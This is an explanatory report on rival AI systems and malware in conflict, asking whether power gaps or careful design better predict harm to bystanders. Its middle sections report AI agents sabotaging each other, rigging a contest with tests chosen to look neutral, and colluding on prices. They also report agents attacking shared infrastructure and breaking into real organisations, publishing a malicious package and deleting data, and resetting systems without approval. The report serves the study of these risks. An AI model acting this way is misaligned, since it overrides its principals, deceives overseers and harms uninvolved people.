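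BrickerBot disabled the devices. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, said that Mirai's attacks had dismayed him. According to Tripwire, he claimed that BrickerBot would first try to fix a device's security and, if that failed, would destroy the device so that no other program could use it. When the security company Radware tested one version on a camera, the camera stopped working, and a factory reset did not restore it.

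Janit0r, the author of BrickerBot, at first claimed to have disabled more than two million devices. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*, a reposted news story, reports his later claim of more than 10 million. Nobody has verified either claim. Radware recorded 1,895 attempts by one version of BrickerBot in almost five days and 1,293 by another in less than 12 hours. Radware's counts confirm that the attacks took place but don't show how many devices they destroyed.

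BrickerBot may have caused an outage at Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider. On 10 April 2017, customers lost their telephone and internet connections. Sierra Tel told them to exchange their modems at its offices but ran out of replacements, and the repairs took almost two weeks. SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider* reports Janit0r's claim that BrickerBot was active on the network at the time and that another program, which he suspected was Mirai, had just infected many of the modems. Sierra Tel confirmed an attack, but the exact cause remains unclear, and the evidence for a fight between two programs is largely Janit0r's own account.

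### Does power or care better predict the harm?

The table compares these cases with Stuxnet. "Selectivity" means how well the attack distinguished its targets from other people's machines.

| Case | Relative power of the sides | Selectivity | Harm to outsiders | Cause of that harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Attackers much stronger | High | Mostly the cost of cleaning computers | Spread beyond the target |
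| NotPetya | Attackers much stronger | Low | Hospital disruption and billions of dollars in losses | Destructive payload on any machine it could enter |
| Viasat | Attackers stronger | Moderate: limited to one network | Lost internet access; 5,800 turbines without remote control | Soldiers and civilians shared the network |
| Welchia against Blaster | Welchia stronger; Blaster did not adapt | Low when searching for machines | Slow or blocked networks | Search traffic |
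| Netsky against Bagle and MyDoom | Roughly even | Low | Infected computers and floods of email | Repeated new versions |
| Mirai's rival operators | Roughly even | Low | Probably the Deutsche Telekom outage | Attempts to infect more devices |
| Hajime against Mirai | Unclear | Low, but with no destructive payload | Little known beyond unauthorised use of devices | Occupation of other people's devices |
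| BrickerBot against Mirai | Unclear | Low | Destroyed devices; possibly the Sierra Tel outage | Deliberate damage to contested devices |

The harm to outsiders corresponds more closely to how carefully a program was designed than to the power gap between the opponents. The attackers were stronger in all three state operations, but the consequences ranged from computers that needed cleaning to hospital systems that shut down. Welchia easily removed Blaster but still disrupted networks that Blaster had never entered. The evenly matched worm writers also harmed outsiders, but NotPetya's victims lost far more to an attacker they had little chance of resisting.

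Power still matters, because an attack as selective as Stuxnet is expensive. A strong attacker has the resources to be careful but may not want to be, and a careless attack by a strong attacker can do more damage than one by a weaker attacker.

Hajime complicates the comparison. It spread widely without permission but did little known damage, because its payload didn't destroy anything. Welchia did damage despite its author's good intentions. Designing such a program carefully therefore means limiting what it does to machines as well as which machines it enters.

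These judgements also rely on hindsight. It is easy to call NotPetya careless now that we know how much damage it did, and someone who rated each program's design without knowing the outcome might rank them differently. The cases aren't a random sample either. They are famous mainly because they did damage or were technically remarkable. Suppose that for every NotPetya there were 50 attacks that disabled their targets and harmed nobody else. Few of the 50 would attract much attention, and some victims would keep quiet. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often attacks hurt outsiders.

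### From fixed rules to systems that plan

All of these programs followed fixed rules. Welchia, for example, could not detect that its searches were overloading a network and slow down, as an AI agent might. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a system that plans would spare bystanders.

These incidents are more informative about the conditions any attacker would face. Hospitals run the same software as military targets, wind farms share networks with soldiers, and some modems freeze when too many programs try to connect. A planner would have to discover such connections before it could avoid them. The people who attacked Viasat could plan, but if Guerrero-Saade is right, they still misjudged how far the damage would reach.

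The people who wrote the rival worms could plan, as AI systems can, so they may be a better guide to how AI systems would behave than the worms are. Bagle's writers responded to Netsky within days, and AI systems that write their own code could respond much faster, leaving the machines' owners less time to react. By his own account, Janit0r chose to destroy devices he couldn't secure rather than leave them to a rival, and an AI system fighting over a data centre could make the same choice.

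## What have AI agents done when they clashed or attacked?

Experiments with AI agents can show whether opponents that plan would stop and negotiate, which fights between worms can't. Researchers have set agents against one another in shared computer systems and practice networks. In 2026, agents also broke into real organisations' computers during tests that went wrong. The experiments involved no real outsiders, and the break-ins, which did hurt outsiders, weren't part of a fight between AI systems.

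### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth held a Python program. Anthropic told each agent to convert the program to a different programming language, but didn't tell it that two other agents had conflicting instructions. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

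Whenever one agent installed its own version of the program, another was likely to replace it. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with sabotage, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and planted hostile code disguised as a rival's work. Some of this code could copy itself.

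Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. Some runs never settled.

The results differed greatly between models. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or didn't settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, most runs settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%).

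That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it counts only the final outcome. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly and aren't necessarily better at coordinating.

The lockouts also show how an even match can become one-sided. The three agents ran on the same model and could all change the shared machine, so none began with a clear advantage. Like the faster of Fearon's two gunslingers, the first agent to lock out its rivals gained control at once. The outcome then depended on how it used that control. Some Mythos agents gave control back, although their rivals could no longer force them to.

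The agents had to find out why they were fighting before they could reach a truce. Many left messages in the project's files explaining their instructions and apologising for the sabotage. They then removed their hostile code and asked for a person to step in. Each agent had at first mistaken a clash of instructions for hostility, which fits the theory that private information can prevent a deal.

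In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program performed best and let the winner keep control. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reasoned that the others shouldn't notice. The losing agents accepted the result, so the truce was peaceful even though it was unfair.

These agents shared a model and risked only failure at a programming task, so real rivals might find it harder to make peace.

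A dishonest opponent could also exploit an agent that trusts too easily. In a separate test, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. When that source lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. An agent that struggles to spot a liar might honour a truce that its rival has already broken.

Three agents are also too few to show how alliances would form and shift in a larger conflict. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that researchers have yet to study conflicts of interest in large populations of agents. They argue that no existing system combines independent goals, shared rules, real autonomy and large scale.

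### Who lost the turf war?

The fighting most obviously harmed the program the agents shared. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking out its rivals because an endless fight would make the live service unusable. Nobody outside the experiment depended on that service, and how a run ended doesn't show how long the program was down. But if it had handled a clinic's appointments, patients might have been unable to book while three agents fought over which programming language to use.

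Users lost too, though at least two of the three would have been disappointed however well the agents behaved, because their instructions contradicted each other. If one agent won by force, its user got the requested language and the other two users' agents were locked out. If the agents held a contest, the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under a rule that no user had approved.

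If one user had asked for Go because the company's engineers knew no other language, a contest based on speed would have ignored that reason and left the company with a program it couldn't maintain. An agent that stopped and asked a person would have protected this user better than one that negotiated a settlement by itself. Anthropic wants agents to work without supervision but also to stop when their instructions are ambiguous, and the experiment shows how these aims can clash.

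The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a power gap between AI systems, because every run used three copies of one model. Anthropic compared groups of weaker agents with groups of stronger ones. It would have needed to run a Mythos 5 agent against a Sonnet 4.6 agent to see whether the stronger one won quickly and whether the shared program survived.

### Agents that think alike

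Similar agents may be easier to predict without being more peaceful. Even agents that run on the same model don't always cooperate, though some decision theorists say they should. In one of Anthropic's experiments, such agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, but they betrayed one another at the same moment, which reduced everyone's rewards.

Cooperation between agents can also hurt outsiders. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each with the same costs and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Real customers would have paid higher prices as a result, as German drivers did after petrol stations adopted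 pricing algorithms.

Agents can also overwhelm a shared system without attacking it. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents that couldn't coordinate flooded it with automatic requests, some as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Searches by the Welchia worm had swamped networks in much the same way.

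Johnson (2026) studied this kind of overload more systematically in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven small language models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, every model decided whether to try to use the resource, without knowing how many it could serve. If too many tried, the resource overloaded. Johnson gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, pumps and ventilators share one wireless channel, and an overload could delay an urgent alert.

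Johnson compared simple and more sophisticated groups of seven agents that shared a limited resource. In the simplest group, each agent chose independently at random. The more sophisticated groups used different models, learned from earlier rounds and, in one version, could form factions. The most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve at least five agents, but the group with factions overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds when it could serve only one.

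The comparison favours the simple agents in one respect, because Johnson built in information that the others had to learn. He set each simple agent's chance of trying to use the resource equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. If the resource had room for one of seven agents, such a group would overload it in only about 26% of rounds.

"Increasing intelligence" in the title also has a narrow meaning. The models were tiny by current standards. Each only predicted how many agents would try next, and separate code turned that prediction into a choice. However, Johnson reports that larger commercial models performed worse in the same game.

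In Johnson's experiment, one type of agent won 84% of its rounds when only one agent could use the resource. Most of these wins came from staying away, because holding back during an overload also counted as a win. The high win rate therefore doesn't show that these agents profited from the disorder. No agent could damage or disable another, so the experiment measures harm from crowding rather than from conflict.

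*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulated world where energy was running out and each could share its energy or attack the other to take some. Under the standard instructions, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o attacked in 16.7% of trials.

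These percentages could come from as few as six trials per model, in which case GPT-4o attacked five times under one description and once under the other. That is too little data to estimate how often AI systems would fight over scarce resources, but it does suggest that the rate can depend on the model and on the description of the situation.

### Attack and defence between equals

Computer security contests come closer to the conflicts that writers on AI risk imagine. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) traces these contests back to the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in 2016 by the American military research agency DARPA. Automated systems competed against each other on a specially built network, scanning computers and repairing flaws without human help. The network had no outside connection, so the contest couldn't affect computers elsewhere.

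Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, staged 23 matches between teams of two Claude Sonnet 4 agents, one to attack and one to defend. Both teams received identical computers with security flaws, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Teams scored points by capturing their opponent's secret files and by keeping their own services running.

Neither side usually did much damage to the other. Twelve matches were draws, and attackers got into the opposing computer in only 13 of 46 attempts. Of the 11 matches with a winner, eight involved no captured files, and in two more both teams captured the same amount, so the team whose own services were disrupted less won those ten matches.

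The defenders often caused that disruption themselves. They repaired at least one flaw for 25 of the 46 teams, but only 11 of those teams also kept their services fully available. Some agents changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke something that worked, which can leave customers without a service just as an attack would.

These matches also test the claim that attack has the advantage in cyberspace. Defenders repaired flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in. When success also required keeping services running, the difference between attack and defence was too small to detect in 23 matches, though the results still allow for a fairly large advantage on either side.

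The rules also limited the damage. Instructions prohibited the agents from destroying systems or blocking access to them, and people sometimes stepped in to redirect an agent. Two AI systems fighting for survival would follow no such rules. A 15-minute match also can't show whether equal opponents would still be fighting a week later.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) put different models against each other in similar 20-minute matches. A model called alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines, and all three performed competitively but not especially well. Different models can still be similar in skill, and matches between similarly skilled models can't show what a large power gap would do.

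### What happens when one side is weaker?

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) studies a power gap by changing the model on only one side. In its simulation, intruders try to fly past a team of defenders to the centre of a region. The intruders always use the same low-cost model, while the defenders use either that model or a much more capable one.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues varied the power gap between attacker and defender on networks of working computers. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines. When each model attacked one set of practice networks, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 secret files and alias2-mini captured none.

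That gap made no difference on two of the networks when the models were defending. With no defender, Opus 4.6 captured all six files on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. Both defenders kept it from capturing any files when they controlled every computer, but lost most of the files when they controlled only one.

The defenders had advantages that compensated for alias2-mini's lack of skill. They could log in as administrators, while the attacker had to break in. Blocking traffic to a known computer is also easier than breaking into an unknown one. Two systems can therefore differ greatly in skill but much less in power, depending on who controls the machines.

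On the larger network, the attacker captured nothing, but the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The score did not count this outage, which would have cut off a real company's customers too. A weak defender could harm bystanders this way even if a much stronger attacker never got in.

The two defenders differed clearly on a more realistic office network. Each had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

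| Defender | Length of the run | Computers taken, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 |
| alias2-mini (weaker than the attacker) | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (same model as the attacker) | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 |

The even match lasted more than twice as long as the unequal one, as the argument about evenly matched systems predicts. But in its quick victory over the weaker defender, the attacker took nearly twice as many computers. If those computers had belonged to bystanders, the power gap would have made them less safe. However, the attacker was trying to take over the network, and it might have stopped sooner if its goal had been to disable a single rival.

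Each row of the table describes only one run, and chance may explain much of the difference. In another run with no defender, the attacker took only six computers in about five hours, partly because some machines crashed. That is the same number it took from the equal defender. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but later accidentally locked itself out of its own machine.

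On a second network, modelled on a hospital group and a government agency, the attacker took no computers from either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attack and blocked it. Alias2-mini put its protections in the wrong places, but existing strong passwords kept the attacker out. The attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to conquer the network when it was undefended, and the defended runs each lasted less than seven hours, so the experiment can't show how much either defender contributed.

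Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company that shares a name with the smaller model, alias2-mini, so they had an interest in showing that the model could compete. They also note that they wrote the defenders' instructions for Opus 4.6 and never adapted them for alias2-mini. Adapting them might have narrowed the gap.

The most worrying behaviour for bystanders appeared when attackers were blocked from their targets. Some then attacked the platform that hosted the exercise, the network that managed it and the defender's own machine. The researchers had to add explicit instructions to stop this. This behaviour gives some support to the fear that a system unable to reach its rival would attack the infrastructure they share. In a commercial data centre, every other customer would depend on that infrastructure too.

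None of these contests varies the power gap in small steps and records the harm to bystanders. Doing so would require many runs with unrelated services on the same network, so that researchers could count the services that failed. Until somebody does this, experiments with AI agents can't settle whether a larger gap protects bystanders.

### Attacks on outsiders without a rival

In 2026 AI agents also attacked real organisations. A separate assessment by Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

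In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database. It was using these organisations to try to reach a secret that wasn't there, and none of them had any part in the test.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to end its task.

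These incidents suggest that an AI attacker's ability to recognise what it has reached may not make it more selective than a worm. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. For this model, better information about permission might have prevented much of the harm.

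Information helped less with Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic strengthened that evidence and ran the model again, but the model's behaviour hardly changed until it was unmistakable. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

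An attacker with these faults could endanger bystanders. If it were searching for a rival's backups and found a hospital server with a similar name, it would have an incentive to conclude that the server belonged to the rival, because otherwise it would have to keep searching. Stuxnet could not reason its way past its fixed checks.

In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It later withdrew that interpretation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic is judging its own products, and it has asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

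The incidents seem to have been rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. But few of those records would have involved both orders to attack and an accidental internet connection, so the search doesn't show how often a model would harm outsiders under those conditions.

Anthropic tried to estimate this by simulating the Mythos 5 incident, so that nobody could get hurt. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after saying they believed the setting was simulated. The newer models' results may therefore overstate how often they would attack a real organisation.

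The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from its testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident separately.

In a larger attack in July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI security test worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them.

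Hugging Face was a bystander to the test, and the agents made the attack on it larger by cooperating. Bystanders can therefore be harmed even when there is little conflict between AI systems. The attack is also a partial exception to Anthropic's finding that similar agents tend to make the same mistake at the same time, since about 500 of the agents didn't join.

Agents can also do damage on a smaller scale by obeying the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts and let 20 researchers try to mislead them for two weeks in February 2026. One researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent couldn't delete individual messages, so it reset its whole email set-up without its owner's approval and lost access to its mail.

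None of these attacks was a conflict between AI systems, so they can't show whether a power gap would have changed the outcome. The models in Anthropic's four incidents each worked alone and had no rival. A rival might have made them more cautious, because a careless attack can reveal the attacker, or it might have made them hurry and check even less.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in nearly every turf war, but in Anthropic's simulated tests it was also the model most willing to attack outsiders. An AI system that makes peace with its rivals may therefore not be careful with everyone else, although the tasks were very different, since one required a working program and the other a successful break-in.

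## How unequal in power are advanced AI systems likely to be?

The effect of a power gap on bystanders matters only if rival AI systems differ much in power, and nobody can yet predict whether they will. No published score combines a system's skill with its number of copies, computing resources, allies and access to other systems. Most scores measure only skill, usually at tasks such as mathematics and programming, and only for models that outsiders have been able to test.

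The power gap also depends on which systems are fighting. Two customers' agents that clash in a data centre may run on the same commercial model and so be equally skilled. A government's restricted system might be far more skilled than an escaped copy of a model that anyone can download.

### The leaders are close together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days.

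These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until the company's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Globaia, an online dashboard that uses Epoch's data, shows the lead passing from one company to another only 12 times over a longer period.

Some changes in which AI model ranks first mean very little. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later table from Epoch has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch's margin of error for each model spans more than 11 points, so its index can't show which is better.

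### How far behind are the others?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of what a system outside the leading companies could do. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the same gap in score can correspond to four months or more than eight, depending on how fast the leaders are improving.

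Skill at breaking into computers matters more in a fight than the overall score. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. The Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

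Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* estimates that a newer version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026. The two estimates overlap and use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has started to grow again.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary more. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

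Epoch's scores support CAISI's estimate for this model. Epoch gives V4-Pro 149.7, close to the 150.0 it gives GPT-5, which was released more than eight months earlier. DeepSeek had compared V4-Pro to GPT-5.4, which scores 156.2.

The gap between leading US and Chinese models can look tiny or large depending on the test. In October 2026 Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that a newer DeepSeek model had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from Artificial Analysis of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The leaders already score above 80% on LiveBench, which leaves little room to show how far ahead they are. Artificial Analysis had also made a change to its method that set Chinese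 models back slightly.

A lagging model may still be able to do serious harm. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to work out how to attack the flaws they repair, and that it built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A stronger rival would not make Firefox users any safer from these attacks.

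### Copies and computing power

A less skilled system might compensate by running more copies of itself. An estimate used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that a model 8 ECI points behind would need roughly three to 11 times as much computing power to do the same amount of AI research. The estimate combines two sets of results from 2023 or earlier. It may not hold for fighting, where extra copies won't help if none of them has the skill to find a rival's vulnerability.

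Computing power can also make a single agent more capable. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes with 50% success. GPT-5.3 Codex first scored 3.1 hours. When the researchers re-ran the tasks it had failed and let it read and write up to 10 million tokens (short pieces of text), its score rose to 10.5 hours.

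At the rate of progress the study measured, that increase equals about ten months of development, while the open-weight model GLM-5 was less than six months behind. Part of the increase may come from giving the model a second chance. Still, two agents running on the same model could differ greatly in ability if one has a much richer owner.

It is hard to establish who has the most computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 trillion trillion calculations, nearly seven times the roughly 9.7 trillion trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the two models have almost the same ECI score. It estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 500 trillion trillion, yet Grok 4 scores lower than either. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

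The size of a company's training runs is also a poor guide to how much hardware it could use in a conflict. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. They found no published data on how much computing power any company uses to run AI systems for its own research.

Some AI systems could eventually have enormously more copies running than others. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce, counting AI agents, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run will largely determine its economic power.

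Lower running costs help followers narrow the gap. The Decoder reports that AISI found open-weight models much cheaper to run than closed ones, so a follower using them can run more copies for the same money.

### Models the public can't see

Public rankings can only include models that someone outside the company has tested. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. One of the models that broke into outsiders' computers in Anthropic's tests was an internal research model. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, says leading companies explicitly hold back stronger models for their own research.

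Suppose the best open-weight model is four months behind the best public closed model, and the closed model's developer holds each new system for three months before release. The real gap is then seven months. If the open-weight developer also holds its models for a month, the gap is six. Epoch's four-month figure probably understates the lag for this reason, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*.

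Secrecy can hide or exaggerate a gap between two leading companies. Suppose company A releases its models as soon as they are ready, while company B waits three months. The two may look equal when B is three months ahead, and if A is ahead, its lead will look larger than it is. The companies' own AI systems might also be unable to tell how large the gap is, and rivals that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight.

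Some companies release a model but restrict what the public can do with it. The developer can use its own copy for attacks that the public version refuses to carry out, which gives it more power than customers who have the same model. Open-weight models have fewer such limits in practice. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on flaws in the Chrome browser, and The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. Kimi K3 was far less skilled than the leading American models, but an ordinary attacker might find it more useful than a better model that refuses.

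### What a lead in months is worth

Globaia says that the length of task an AI system can complete by itself doubles every four months. At that rate, if two systems follow the same path and one is t months ahead, it can complete tasks 2^(t/4) times as long. The table applies this formula to some of the gaps above and shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast.

| Lead | Ratio of task lengths if they double every four months | Ratio if they double every two months |
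|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time at the top of the ECI) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Three months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Four months (open-weight lag, May 2026) | 2 | 4 |
| Seven months (average Chinese lag since 2023) | 3.4 | 11 |
| Twelve months | 8 | 64 |

How much a lead on these measures helps a system depends on the target, so none of these numbers is a ratio of power. Suppose one system can usually complete tasks that take a person up to eight hours, while its rival can usually complete only those that take up to one hour. If breaking into a certain server takes half an hour of skilled work, both can probably do it, and the eightfold lead gives the stronger one little advantage. If it takes five hours, the stronger system will usually succeed and the weaker one will usually fail.

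The ratio also leaves out hardware and position. A system with a twelve-month lead and a hundred processors might lose to one with a million processors. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a much weaker model could keep out a stronger attacker as long as it controlled every computer on the network.

ECI scores are no easier to convert. A score of 161 is about 5% higher than 153, but Cunningham and colleagues define capability in their calculations as the exponential of the score, which makes the same 8-point gap a roughly 3,000-fold difference. They note that such figures depend on the choice of scale. Neither number measures a system's chance of winning a fight.

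### Will leads grow?

Bostrom's case for a decisive lead relies on very fast progress. Kokotajlo proposed a gradual version in which AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times, would then equal a 30-year lead at the Industrial Revolution's pace. He thought that states with 30-year leads had been able to dominate others.

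The size of the power gap depends on how fast secrets leak. Suppose rivals normally copy an invention three years after the leader makes it. If AI makes progress ten times as fast but copying still takes three years, the leader is ahead by 30 years of progress at the old rate. If AI also makes copying ten times as fast, rivals catch up in about four months, and the lead is again worth only three years of progress at the old rate. Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, but the speed of copying remains central to the dispute.

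#### Copying and its limits

People who expect small leads think AI will spread through trade and theft too quickly for anyone to get far ahead. The record since 2024 mostly supports this view. No model has kept the top ECI score for long, and Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less before. However, stealing a model can close a gap in skill while leaving any gap in hardware unchanged.

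Companies can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware says that many people credit distillation for much of China's recent progress, although several Chinese companies deny this. A model trained this way may be weaker where the original's answers give it little to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on browser attacks. If American models often refuse to write such attacks, an imitator would see few examples of them.

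Governments and companies can make copying harder. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and some companies hide the reasoning their models write before answering. The US government has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough chips. Tom's Hardware says the gap could grow to nine months as a result. A lead could therefore widen even if AI never sped up its own development.

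#### AI that improves AI

The main reason to expect much larger leads is that AI systems now help build their successors. A company with a better system could do research faster, which would give it an even better system. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress without more researchers or computing power.

In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, so training needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort. They assume that 1% more research effort raises efficiency by about 1% in the long run, because both have historically roughly tripled every year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 of an ECI point. The loop sustains itself only if that gain increases research effort by more than 1%, which works out to more than about 15% per ECI point.

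Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. That matches a 9% gain per point compounded over 16 points, whereas a 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

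Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey, by METR, technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same method would be only 2–4% per point. But an average can hide a recent increase. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total would still be roughly fourfold, and the loop would already be close to sustaining itself.

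The companies' other measurements suggest AI is contributing more, but don't measure how much research has sped up. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. It also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

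OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have been at most 1% at the start, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase shows how much computing OpenAI was willing to devote to coding AI, and only indirectly how much it benefited.

These companies benefit if people believe their systems are speeding up research. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw both sincere beliefs and "some marketing" in Anthropic's account.

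#### What could slow the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company with a million AI researchers could still have to wait for chips. AI may also speed up only some of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary spurts of growth. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding more agents and computing power leads to more waste and repetition, and predicts that progress will be closer to a straight line than an explosion.

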